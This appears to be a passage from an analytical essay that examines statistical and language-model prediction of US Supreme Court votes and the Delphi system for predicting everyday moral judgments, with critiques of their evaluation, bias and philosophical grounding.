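Katz and colleagues' model uses the time since oral argument as an input, which could be criticised as leakage because quick decisions are usually unanimous. They reply that a forecaster can update this number as the weeks go by, so it uses no knowledge of the future. That is fair for someone who revises a forecast until the day of the ruling, but it doesn't help a party who wants to know the odds when argument ends. When Stiglitz reran the random forest on the 2024 term, it predicted 75 per cent of cases correctly. With only the information available at argument, it predicted 73 per cent correctly,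 the same as always predicting "reverse".

### Filings and the justices' questions

The trees and the forest use categories that experts assigned to each case, and nothing the parties wrote. Stiglitz instead started with the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. He first used general language models to extract the legal stakes of each case and other relevant details. He recorded from the transcripts how often each justice questioned each side, how friendly or hostile the questions were, and who interrupted whom. He left out press commentary and the time the Court took to decide.

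He then took Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) to give the probability that a named justice votes to reverse in a given case. The whole dataset has about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes, far fewer than were used for the random forest.

Predicting the outcome of a case from the nine justices' individual probabilities also requires an estimate of how closely their votes are linked, because justices influence one another and respond to the same arguments. If each justice has a 60 per cent chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority for reversal is about 73 per cent when they vote independently and 60 per cent when they always vote together. Stiglitz simulates each case 10,000 times, with the justices' votes partly linked, and counts how often a majority reverses. He set the strength of the link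 using separate cases.

His results table compares all the designs on the 2024 term. The results for the older models come from his own reruns, with some changes to their training data.

| Predictor, tested on the 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Six facts about the case (2004 design) | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, with time taken to decide | 68% | 75% |
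| Random forest, without it | 68% | 73% |
| Stiglitz's model, without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Stiglitz's full model | 74% | 82% |
| Human crowd on FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |

Leakage through the Llama model is unlikely, since Meta released it in July 2024, before the term began. But the summaries written by the language models that extracted the details could contain hints of the results if those models' training data included news of the 2024 rulings.

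### What five cases can prove

The Court reversed in 41 of the 56 cases in Stiglitz's test and affirmed in the other 15, so always predicting "reverse" would have been right 73 per cent of the time. His model was right in 46 cases, or 82 per cent, which is five more cases than always predicting "reverse".

According to his precision and recall figures, the model answered "affirm" nine times and was right seven times, a net gain of five over the simple rule. In the other 47 cases it gave the same answer as the rule. If the two were equally good, so that each had an even chance of being right whenever they disagreed, the model would be right in at least seven of nine disagreements about 9 per cent of the time. The result is therefore some evidence of skill, but it falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. An accuracy of 46 out of 56 is also compatible with a true accuracy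 anywhere from about 70 to 90 per cent, and the lower end is below the baseline.

The vote-level result looks firmer, since the model predicted over 40 more of the 501 votes correctly than the baseline did. But the votes are not independent, because when the Court rules unanimously, one misreading of the case can produce nine wrong votes. Stiglitz acknowledges that the sample of cases is small and has been posting live forecasts for the 2025 term, which would provide a second term of evidence.

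Stiglitz's results for individual justices should also be compared with the baseline of always predicting "reverse". The model's accuracy ranges from 67 per cent for Samuel Alito to 86 per cent for Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Stiglitz lists Roberts, at 77 per cent, among the more predictable justices, but the reported figures imply that Roberts voted to reverse about three times out of four, so the model predicted only one or two more of his votes correctly than the baseline would have. For Brett Kavanaugh, the baseline would have done at least as well as the model. The model was 70 per cent accurate for Neil Gorsuch, but he voted to reverse only 29 times out of 53, so it beat the baseline by 15 points.

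### Calibration

Stiglitz's model also gives probabilities, which for votes are off by about six percentage points on average. There are too few cases to measure this error reliably at the case level. The model's Brier score for cases is 0.16, compared with about 0.20 for a system that gave every case a 73 per cent chance of reversal.

The model was right in every case where it was at least 75 per cent confident. Stiglitz presents this as self-knowledge, which most people lack. The record is a little too good for a calibrated forecaster, because predictions made with 80 per cent confidence should be wrong one time in five. It may be luck, or the model may be underconfident when it has strong evidence.

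He also uses the probabilities to test an old theory by the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein. They argued that parties settle when one side is clearly going to win, so the disputes that reach a court should be close to even. The model's predicted probabilities of reversal fit this theory. They average 65 per cent, with most not far above 50 and very few near 0 or 100. But the clustering may reflect either how uncertain the cases are or how little the model has learned about them, since a model that had learned almost nothing would also put every case near the average and could still be well calibrated.

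### What the justices give away

Roberts studied 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions at oral argument lost 86 per cent of the time. Shortly after joining the Court, he disagreed with the many political scientists who have regarded oral argument as a ceremony with little effect on the result.

To measure how much oral argument improves predictions, Stiglitz trained a second version of his model without the transcripts. This version still had the briefs, the lower court's decision and fourteen years of voting history. It predicted 70 per cent of votes and 71 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 74 and 82 per cent for the full model. It got 40 cases right, one fewer than always answering "reverse" would have. It identified only 3 of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, while the full model identified 7.

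The transcripts raised accuracy by at least ten points for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly at all for Alito, Barrett, Kavanaugh or Clarence Thomas. For Gorsuch, the version without transcripts was right about 55 per cent of the time, no better than always answering "reverse". Stiglitz suggests that some justices may reveal which way they lean when they ask questions, and that others may have a more complicated approach to the law, which their past votes alone don't capture.

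A justice's question can reveal which way the justice leans or point to a real weakness in a lawyer's argument, and often it does both. The experiment therefore can't show that the model learned only about the justices from their questions, but it does show that much of the model's success depends on hearing from them after they have studied the case. Forecasting at that stage is closer to detecting a decision the justices have partly made than to working out what the law requires.

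Predictions based on oral argument can also be wrong. Feldman describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a 2026 case about whether police may obtain the location records of phones near a crime. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow it. The Court then ruled 6–3 that the government's acquisition of Okello Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

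### Why June is easy

Stiglitz's model correctly predicted about 90 per cent of the cases decided in June, but only 67 per cent of those decided from March to May. June cases might be expected to be the hardest to forecast, because the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings then, at the end of its term, and these take longest to negotiate and write. The model had no information about the month of decision, so it couldn't have learned to treat June cases differently.

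He suggests that these cases are controversial because they divide the justices along familiar ideological lines, which the model has learned. His breakdown by vote margin supports this. The model predicted 86 per cent of votes correctly in six-to-three decisions, many of which set the six conservatives against the three liberals. It predicted 68 per cent correctly in five-to-four decisions and 66 per cent in seven-to-two decisions, where the coalitions are less familiar. However, he gives no baseline for the monthly figures. If the Court reversed in nearly all of its June cases, always predicting "reverse" would also have been accurate that month.

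Lopsided decisions aren't always easy to predict. Stiglitz reports that the model missed five of the six unanimous decisions to affirm, and he thinks it defaults to predicting "reverse" when a technical case gives it little information. But his breakdown by vote margin implies only three errors in all 23 unanimous cases, so one of these figures must be wrong.

### The human crowd

In 2009 Josh Blackman, one of the three researchers behind the random forest, founded FantasySCOTUS, a league in which members of the public predict the justices' votes. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 participants. Blackman recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that the best players got up to 85 per cent of cases right. Among thousands of players, some will have a lucky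 term, so the top score overstates what a good forecaster can expect. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the best results, since the same person won in both the 2022 and 2023 terms.

In the 2024 term the crowd predicted 81 per cent of votes correctly, seven points more than Stiglitz's model, but only 76 per cent of cases, six points fewer than the model. Stiglitz describes the model's case-level result as surpassing human performance. The model did beat the crowd on cases that term, but in his breakdown of 54 cases by margin, it got 44 right and the crowd got 42. A difference of two cases is far too small to establish which is better, even before allowing for the inconsistency in that breakdown.

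The crowd also has more information and time than the model. Players can read expert commentary, follow the news, notice how long the Court is taking and change their answers until just before the ruling, while the model's prediction is fixed when oral argument ends. The crowd's lead on votes is therefore weak evidence that people would predict the justices better than the model with the same information and deadline. The experts of 2002, who had to answer before argument, did much worse than today's crowd, though the two groups faced different cases and different justices.

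General language models have also come close to the crowd. Amit Haim and colleagues tested prompted models on the 2023 term, and Stiglitz notes that the best of them did slightly worse than that term's human players. AI forecasting has since improved quickly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Any remaining human lead in predicting the Supreme Court may therefore not last long.

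### Language models and party lines

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four models were released before the term opened, so their training data couldn't have contained the rulings. Stillwell and Harrington found that the models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case.

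A hypothetical forecaster that always predicts the six conservatives will vote to reverse liberal rulings and uphold conservative ones, and the three liberals will do the opposite, scores well over many cases without considering any legal argument. When the Court splits along those lines, the forecaster gets all nine votes right. When the Court unanimously reverses a liberal ruling, the forecaster still gets six votes and the outcome right. It does badly only when some conservatives vote with the liberals or when all nine justices vote the way it expected only the liberals to vote. For example, if the Court unanimously reverses a conservative ruling, the forecaster gets three votes right and the outcome wrong.

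The four models erred as this forecaster would, predicting too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes a similar result from the previous term. A popular AI model, given the briefs in each case, predicted unanimity in 21 per cent of cases, but 42 per cent were unanimous.

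Comparing a model with a baseline that always predicts "reverse" can't reveal this problem, because a model can beat that baseline using only information about which justices are conservative. A better test would compare the model with a rule based on ideology alone. Feldman makes this kind of comparison for the 2025 term, using 56 signed decisions and 495 votes. He compares measures of the questioning at oral argument, Martin–Quinn scores (which place each justice on a left–right scale according to their voting record), combinations of the two, and a rule that always picks the party that brought the case.

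The Economist's SCOTUSbot models the justices explicitly, building a "digital twin" of each one from their votes, speeches and writings, and uses the twins to predict cases. *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (The Economist, May 2026) reported the bot's forecast that President Trump would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, by eight votes to one. He lost, with members of both ideological blocs voting against him. The magazine and the forecasting site Good Judgment Open also invited the public to compete against the bot in the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which covered several of the term's most consequential cases. A contest on headline cases can't measure accuracy across a term, and knowing the justices' ideology is likely to help prediction most in these cases.

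### Judges' names in other courts

Most courts sit in smaller groups, so lawyers may not know who will decide a case until late in the process. In the US federal appeals courts, a panel of three judges normally hears each appeal. Stiglitz reports that the appeals court for the District of Columbia names the panel about two months before argument, the Eighth Circuit about one month before, and some others only on the morning of argument. Judge Harry Edwards of the District of Columbia court said that early notice might lead some parties to settle to avoid certain panels, and that the court was happy to have fewer cases. He denied that the choice of panel affected outcomes, but parties may settle simply because they believe it does. Companies now sell analyses of individual judges' records to trial lawyers.

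In France, Article 33 of the justice reform act of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule, accepting that profiling could put pressure on judges and encourage litigants to seek out a favourable court. Repeating the Strasbourg surname test on French judges could therefore be a crime, although forecasting from the facts of a case remains legal.

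The restriction protects judges from profiling, but it also makes unfair differences between judges harder to expose. Comparing judges' records is the obvious way to find out whether two judges in the same court treat similar cases very differently. Other courts make profiling harder by publishing less. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single unsigned judgment without dissents, so outsiders cannot train a program on its members' votes.

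### Predicting the judges without knowing the law

Sotomayor told law students in 2026 that she had heard of a system with a very high success rate at predicting the Court. She thought this was bad, "because it shows we're way too predictable" (Fischer, *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns*). Whether she is right to worry depends on why the justices are predictable. A high success rate would be good news if it came from clear law that any careful reader would apply in the same way.

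Vote-level accuracy can't measure knowledge of the law in that sense. Suppose a program correctly predicts all nine votes in a six-to-three decision. The majority and the dissenters disagree about which result the law requires, so they can't all be right, but the program gets full marks for matching every vote. As it gets better at predicting the dissenters, more of its score comes from matching votes that the Court itself treats as mistaken.

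A predictor that relies on the judges also depends on their staying in office. The 2004 design had to start again when the bench changed, and the random forest has to start again for each new justice. A lawyer who knows the relevant statute can still say something about a case when a new justice arrives.

Predicting votes correctly can require some knowledge of the law. In *Thompson v. United States*, decided in the 2024 term, the Court considered whether a statute that makes it a crime to give certain bodies "false" information also covers statements that are misleading but not false. Stiglitz's model predicted that Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, and he suspects that it relied on their usual lack of sympathy for defendants. They voted to reverse, possibly because both take the wording of statutes seriously. To predict their votes correctly, a system would have needed to include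 both this fact about the judges and the legal fact that the statute says "false" and not "misleading".

The Supreme Court is also an extreme test case. It picks cases that have divided other courts, and Stiglitz accepts that it often makes law in these cases rather than following it. When the legal materials allow either answer, the best a forecaster can do is know the judges. In lower courts, existing rules settle many cases, and for those cases the rules are better evidence of the outcome than the judge's name.

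Stiglitz proposes using predictability to measure how well the law guides people. On this view, citizens can tell what is expected of them in areas where his model does well, such as judicial power. His own June result counts against this. If the model does best when the justices divide along ideological lines, a high score may mean only that the outcome depended on who was on the bench. A business planning ten years ahead can rely on a clear statute, but not on a forecast that would change if one justice retired.

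## Predicting everyday moral judgments: the Delphi system

A program that predicts everyday moral judgments has to generalise from what many strangers think about many small acts, rather than learn the habits of nine judges on a court. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in an act and get back a short verdict such as "it's rude". People sent it more than four million queries and soon began posting its worst answers on social media. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and two later attempts to repair it.

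### The Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million short descriptions of acts, each with a judgment attached. They compiled the collection mainly from four existing datasets of crowdworkers' judgments.

The largest is Social Chemistry, whose workers read situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories, and wrote rules of thumb about them. Each rule pairs a judgment ("it's rude") with an action ("running the blender at 5am"). For Moral Stories, workers received a norm and wrote a story around it, with one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it. Social Bias Frames contains social media posts that workers marked for offensiveness, and the Delphi team rephrased each post as the act of posting it. The fourth dataset, ETHICS, contains short scenarios. Its creators chose uncontroversial ones,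 so it leaves out dilemmas like mercy killing. The counts below come from Jiang and colleagues' earlier paper.

| Dataset | What it supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Actions that follow or break a given norm | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts, offensive or not | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday scenarios | 20,948 |

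The other 28,296 examples are pairs of actions from *Scruples*. The team used them to train a mode that compares two actions, but does not intend people to use that mode.

The Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples come from far fewer separate human judgments, because a program used templates to write several versions of each item. An action from Social Chemistry appears with and without the situation that prompted it, and each of those versions also appears as a question. Each story in Moral Stories yields twelve examples, so its 144,000 examples come from about 12,000 stories. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules of thumb but supplies nearly nine-tenths of the Norm Bank, so Delphi is largely a model of that one dataset.

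The program also generated statements that nobody had judged. For example, one rule of thumb is "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "Yes, it's ok". The program reversed it to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with the answer "No, it's ok". It also varied the punctuation, capitals and grammar so that Delphi would handle careless typing.

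### From query to answer

The team built Delphi from Unicorn, a version of Google's T5-11B language model that earlier researchers had trained further on common-sense questions. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Common sense matters because many moral judgments depend on how the world works. For example, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong only because electricity can hurt the child. The team trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank for about three days to produce Delphi.

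When a user types "killing a bear to please a child", Delphi splits the phrase into fragments and turns each one into a list of numbers. Its network combines these lists layer by layer, so that its representation of "killing" comes to depend on "bear" and "to please a child". It then builds an answer one fragment at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next fragment at each step. The answer consists of a class (positive, negative or discretionary, which means the choice is up to the individual) and a short phrase, separated by tags. Delphi's phrase for this example is "it's wrong", as it is for "killing a bear", but for "killing a bear to save a child" it is "it's okay".

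Training adjusted Delphi's parameters until its answers resembled the workers' answers, and whatever it picked up about good reasons for killing is spread across those parameters. Delphi doesn't look up a rule about killing animals or weigh the bear's life against the child's pleasure. It also doesn't give reasons for its answers, because the answer format has no place for them.

### What the 92.8 per cent measures

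To get Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent, the researchers drew 1,000 examples from the test set, asked three crowdworkers whether Delphi's answer to each was plausible, and took the majority view. The score is closer to an approval rate than to strict accuracy, since a rater could approve an answer that differed from the recorded label. The distinction makes little difference to the number, because the team also reports an accuracy of 93.2 per cent on a test set of 98,627 examples.

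Neither figure comes with a majority baseline. Some of the team's scores merge "positive" with "discretionary", so Delphi only has to separate the acts people condemn from all others. The test examples come from the same datasets, templates and kinds of worker as the training examples, so they test how well Delphi handles new acts but not how well it would predict different people's judgments.

Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the training examples, or roughly a thousand. The other 99.9 per cent added about six points. Most of the ability to match these workers was therefore either already in Unicorn or very easy to learn. This weakens the team's case that machines need a large "moral textbook", but doesn't defeat it, since the extra data removed nearly half of the remaining errors.

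The kind of training example also mattered. The team trained one version only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included more specific acts, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed version scored 89.7 per cent and the simple one 87.1 per cent, even though the mixed training set was one-seventh the size.

To test how Delphi handles context, the researchers also wrote 259 situations by adding details to basic acts, and collected people's judgments of them. Delphi rates driving a friend to the airport as acceptable, for example, but not in a stolen car. It rates speaking loudly in a library as rude, as acceptable if the library is on fire, and as rude again if the speaker lied about the fire. Its accuracy on these situations was 16.1 points higher than GPT-3's. Whenever an added detail made people's judgment of an act more or less favourable, Delphi's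 answer moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change.

This is the best evidence in the paper that Delphi's verdicts depend on more than the verb. But the test is small, the researchers wrote it themselves, and many of the details are familiar signals like theft, lying and emergencies. Delphi also handled some of the situations badly. It answered "it's okay" to mixing bleach with ammonia for an experiment, and "it's dangerous" only when the query added that the person wasn't wearing goggles, although the mixture gives off toxic gas in both cases.

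### GPT-4 and later models

GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some from the Norm Bank. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 per cent and GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a language model to predict human moral judgment.

The comparison can't support that conclusion. A handful of examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points but can hardly have taught it much about right and wrong. More likely, they showed it what kind of answers these workers give and how the workers phrase them. Delphi had learned those habits from over a million examples, and GPT-4 was given no examples in this comparison.

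The comparison also covers only models from 2023 and earlier. Research on newer models mostly measures something else, so it provides no score to compare with Delphi's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. This figure isn't comparable with the same model's 79.4 per cent, because a correlation measures whether the model and the people put the scenarios in a similar order. A model that rated every act one point too harshly could still get a perfect correlation. Leakage is also a risk, because the scenarios came from published psychology studies that may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. The same paper cites an experiment in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist. This is evidence that the model argues persuasively,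 but the experiment didn't measure how often it would predict a crowd's verdict.

Several studies examine how models reach their verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how far a model leans towards "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to the act. On its scale, where zero means no bias, the components of this bias reached 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 5 at a low reasoning setting but stayed below 0.03 for GPT-5.5 at a high one. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models rank values consistently, for example whether a model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above politeness also puts honesty above politeness. It covers GPT-5.2 and four other models, but only with reasoning switched off. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that a model can judge acts much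 as people do while attributing different motives to those involved.

These results are consistent with the view that matching the common verdict on simple acts is no longer the hard part. The best models of 2026 would probably do better on the Norm Bank than GPT-4 did without examples, but this is a guess rather than a measured result.

### Rights, customs and genocide

The Delphi team used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to test Delphi for prejudice. They wrote 38 templates, such as "{identity} have the right to equal pay", and filled them with 213 identities, such as "women" or "homeless people", to make 8,094 statements. They assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration and counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error.

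Delphi disagreed 1.3 per cent of the time, or about 105 times. The error rate was higher for identities based on wealth and class (6.07 per cent), where poor and homeless people fared worst, and for continent of origin (2.96 per cent). Delphi made no errors on gender or sexual orientation.

Some of the errors may come from ambiguous wording, since "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about what everyone is owed or about what the law allows in practice. When the researchers changed the wording to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. But the ambiguity can't explain why Delphi still denied some rights to homeless people and to people from North Korea.

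Delphi judged some local customs correctly and others incorrectly. It correctly labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

The most embarrassing mistakes came from queries that attached a good purpose to a terrible act, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". People see at once that creating jobs can't justify genocide, but Delphi had learned from examples in which an added purpose often does excuse an act, as saving a child excuses killing a bear. Its training data probably included very few examples in which the purpose makes no difference, because workers writing about everyday situations such as roommates and weddings have little reason to mention acts like genocide. The team says that the Norm Bank underrepresented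 trade-offs of this kind.

### Two repairs

The team first tried to improve Delphi by adding training data. They picked 78,131 queries that the public had typed into the demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. At least three workers looked at each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these corrections and the Norm Bank. Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.7 per cent on the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3 per cent for Delphi. With the "should" wording, the error rate for Delphi+ was 0.1 per cent.

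Correcting answers this way is quick, but workers who see an answer before giving their own may let a doubtful one stand. The method also offers less protection against strange queries that nobody has tried yet, because it fixes the kinds of mistakes that users have already found.

The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the network with explicit rules. Delphi had classed the query "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. Delphi-Hybrid first paraphrases the query and splits it into parts, "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi judges each of these separately. Another part of the program then applies rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. To find the relevant principles, it uses a model called COMET to list likely motives and consequences of the act, then looks for morally loaded words among them.

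All these judgments become points in a graph, and the program draws a line between any two that contradict each other. It then decides which judgments to keep by making this sum as large as possible:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the judgment's weight. For each contradictory pair, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the program drops at least one of the two judgments and 0 if it keeps both. Dropping a judgment therefore lowers the score by its weight, and resolving a contradiction raises the score by one. Delphi's answers to the whole query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its answers to the parts and the verdicts of the rules have a weight of 1. So the program will drop Delphi's answer to the whole query only if that answer contradicts at least three of the judgments the program keeps. The final verdict is the majority view among the remaining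 judgments.

In the genocide example, Delphi gave a neutral answer to the original wording of the query but negative answers to two paraphrases and to "mass genocide". The rules' verdicts and the final verdict were also negative.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on a set of difficult queries from the public and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets a person trace which judgments led to a verdict, which Delphi alone does not. But the method mainly improves consistency, so it works best when Delphi's mistake depends on how the query is worded. If Delphi had given the same bad answer to every paraphrase, each of those answers would have counted three times as much as a rule, and together they could have outweighed the rules.

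### Rawls's two procedures

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls imagined asking many people to judge many moral cases and looking for patterns in their answers. A philosopher could then state these patterns as principles and apply them to new cases. Rawls never carried this out, but the team argues that crowdsourcing and neural networks have now made it practical.

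Delphi's developers give two reasons for starting from examples instead of principles. First, machines struggle to apply abstract rules that conflict, as "don't lie" and "don't hurt your loved ones" do when the truth would hurt a relative. This reason was stronger in 2021, before language models routinely followed written instructions. Second, people don't agree on moral principles, so researchers who choose some would be imposing their own values.

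In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that moral theory has to "work from both ends". We sometimes revise a principle because it gives an unacceptable answer in a particular case, and sometimes give up a judgment because it conflicts with a principle we have good reason to hold. The aim is to make principles and judgments fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. The Delphi team cites this as the model for its repairs, which use principles to correct the crowd's prejudices.

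Delphi resembles Rawls's 1951 procedure less than it first appears to. Rawls wanted principles that people could read and dispute, but the patterns Delphi found are encoded in its network, where people can't read them. He also restricted the procedure to competent judges, meaning reasonable and well-informed people with some sympathy for everyone involved, and to judgments they had made carefully and with nothing to gain. The Norm Bank applies no such test to its workers. The team notes that critics have questioned the competence of the judges in similar studies, and replies that these methods have proved reliable for describing patterns in people's judgments. That is a fair defence of the description, but Rawls imposed his restrictions to get judgments worth building a theory on.

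Delphi-Hybrid resembles the reflective equilibrium Rawls described in 1971 even less. It can drop a judgment that conflicts with Gert's principles, but it never revises a principle in response to a case. The researchers did some of that work themselves when they decided which of Delphi's answers needed correcting. They accept that Delphi "does not complete both ends of reflective equilibrium".

### Does Delphi describe opinion or give verdicts?

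In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticised the first version of Delphi. Their main objection concerns the difference between descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right, and normative ethics, which tries to work out what is right. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, but it answers "it's wrong" where a survey would report that most people disapprove. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral judgment always ranks some states of the world above others, so a system that produces moral judgments is normative whatever its makers intend.

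Jiang and colleagues reply that they aim only to describe moral common sense. They don't endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and they say that drawing conclusions about how people ought to act would take further argument. In 2025 they added that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's everyday decisions.

The objection does not hold in every case. A travel writer can say that it is rude to eat with the left hand in Sri Lanka without condemning anyone. The reply depends on readers being able to tell that a sentence is a report. It works for the experiments, where Delphi's output is a prediction that researchers compare with crowdworkers' answers.

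It works less well for the public demo. Someone who asked about driving a friend to the airport without a licence was told "you shouldn't", with no mention of whose opinion that was. The website warned users not to treat the answers as advice, but an answer such as "most of the US workers we asked would object to this" would have been a better safeguard and answered most of the objection.

The defense that Delphi only describes people's moral judgments does not apply to the corrections made to it. In the human-rights test, the team counted every departure from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an error, whatever the crowd might think, and then trained Delphi+ to make fewer such errors. This was reasonable, but it meant deciding which opinions a machine should repeat. Researchers have also used Delphi to steer other programs, treating its output as a standard.

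### The average opinion

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average view as the correct one. They cite a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They argue that nothing similar exists for morality, and that majorities have often been badly wrong. Hostility to Roma people is the majority view in parts of Europe today, and a model trained on opinions there could learn it. Talat and colleagues think societies improve their morals through argument and dissent, which a machine that returns the average can't take part in.

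The Delphi team accepts much of this. It argues for top-down principles because crowds share prejudices, and it says that morality varies between societies and changes over time. But it also cites research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found important similarities between people's moral systems, and sees this as a reason for optimism about teaching machines the norms that nearly everyone shares.

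This is a good answer for acts like murder and theft, where a machine that has learned the common view is unlikely to mislead anyone. It doesn't help with contested acts, where people are most likely to want an opinion. The high score may also be partly due to the choice of cases, since ETHICS excludes divisive scenarios by design. The score is little evidence about acts on which the workers themselves would disagree.

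Another complaint is that the Norm Bank mixes morality with other things. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but wrongs nobody. It outputs "you shouldn't" for a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a matter of religious rules, and for a pregnant woman drinking it, which is a matter of health. The 2025 paper defends a broad collection by citing psychologists who argue that no coherent line separates moral norms from social conventions. That argument would justify including judgments about rudeness, but not judgments about allergies, which involve neither kind of norm.

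In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi judged 11 of the 16 to be wrong. Its judgments were therefore inaccurate here even as descriptions of what people think. This may be partly because Delphi has a single negative class for everything from bad taste to murder.

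Talat and colleagues' last objection is that nobody is responsible for the judgments Delphi produces. A worker who judges an act can defend or withdraw the judgment, but Delphi recombines thousands of such judgments into new ones that no worker made or even knows about. The graph in Delphi-Hybrid helps a little, because critics can use it to see which judgments to challenge. It doesn't determine who has to consider the criticism, and a warning that Delphi isn't ready to give advice only postpones deciding who is responsible.

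### Whose values Delphi learned

Fraser and colleagues reasoned that if Delphi generalises to new acts, it must have learned some general principles, and they tried to find out which. They adapted standard questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral values. Because Delphi's only possible answers are approval, disapproval and neutrality, they rewrote each statement in several ways and counted how often the answers agreed with it.

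Delphi's answers to these questionnaires ranked personal autonomy above religious and community values, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. In other studies, young, liberal and highly educated Westerners tend to answer similarly. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect the values of the people who supplied its data.

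The match is plausible but loose. The researchers had little information about the workers' politics and no second model, trained on different workers, to compare with Delphi. Some of their results also don't fit. They gave Delphi five stories about disgusting but harmless acts, including one about a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. People who judge mainly by autonomy and harm tend not to call such acts wrong, but Delphi rated all five as wrong.

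Delphi was also less consistent than a set of principles would be. It approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, although it had rejected every statement in favour of harming some people to help others. It disagreed that an action that follows tradition "can never be wrong", but also disagreed that such an action "may be wrong". Fraser and colleagues tolerate inconsistency more readily in a person than in a program that gives answers to the public, because the program works as a policy.

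The Delphi team concedes in its 2025 paper that the Norm Bank comes mainly from educated, white workers in the United States, and it calls for data from a wider range of people. This disclosure helps researchers who read the paper, but not users who see only "it's wrong". It also weakens the second reason for learning from examples, which was to keep the team's own values out of the system. Someone still had to choose the workers and the situations they judged, and the team acknowledges that some choices of this kind were unavoidable.

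According to Fraser and colleagues, an early version of the Delphi demo answered "It's murder" to "aborting a baby", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew survey, 59 per cent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent thought it should be illegal in all or most. A user could not have learned from either answer that the country is divided, and a user who saw both could not have known why the verdict had changed.

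## What a verdict label records when people disagree

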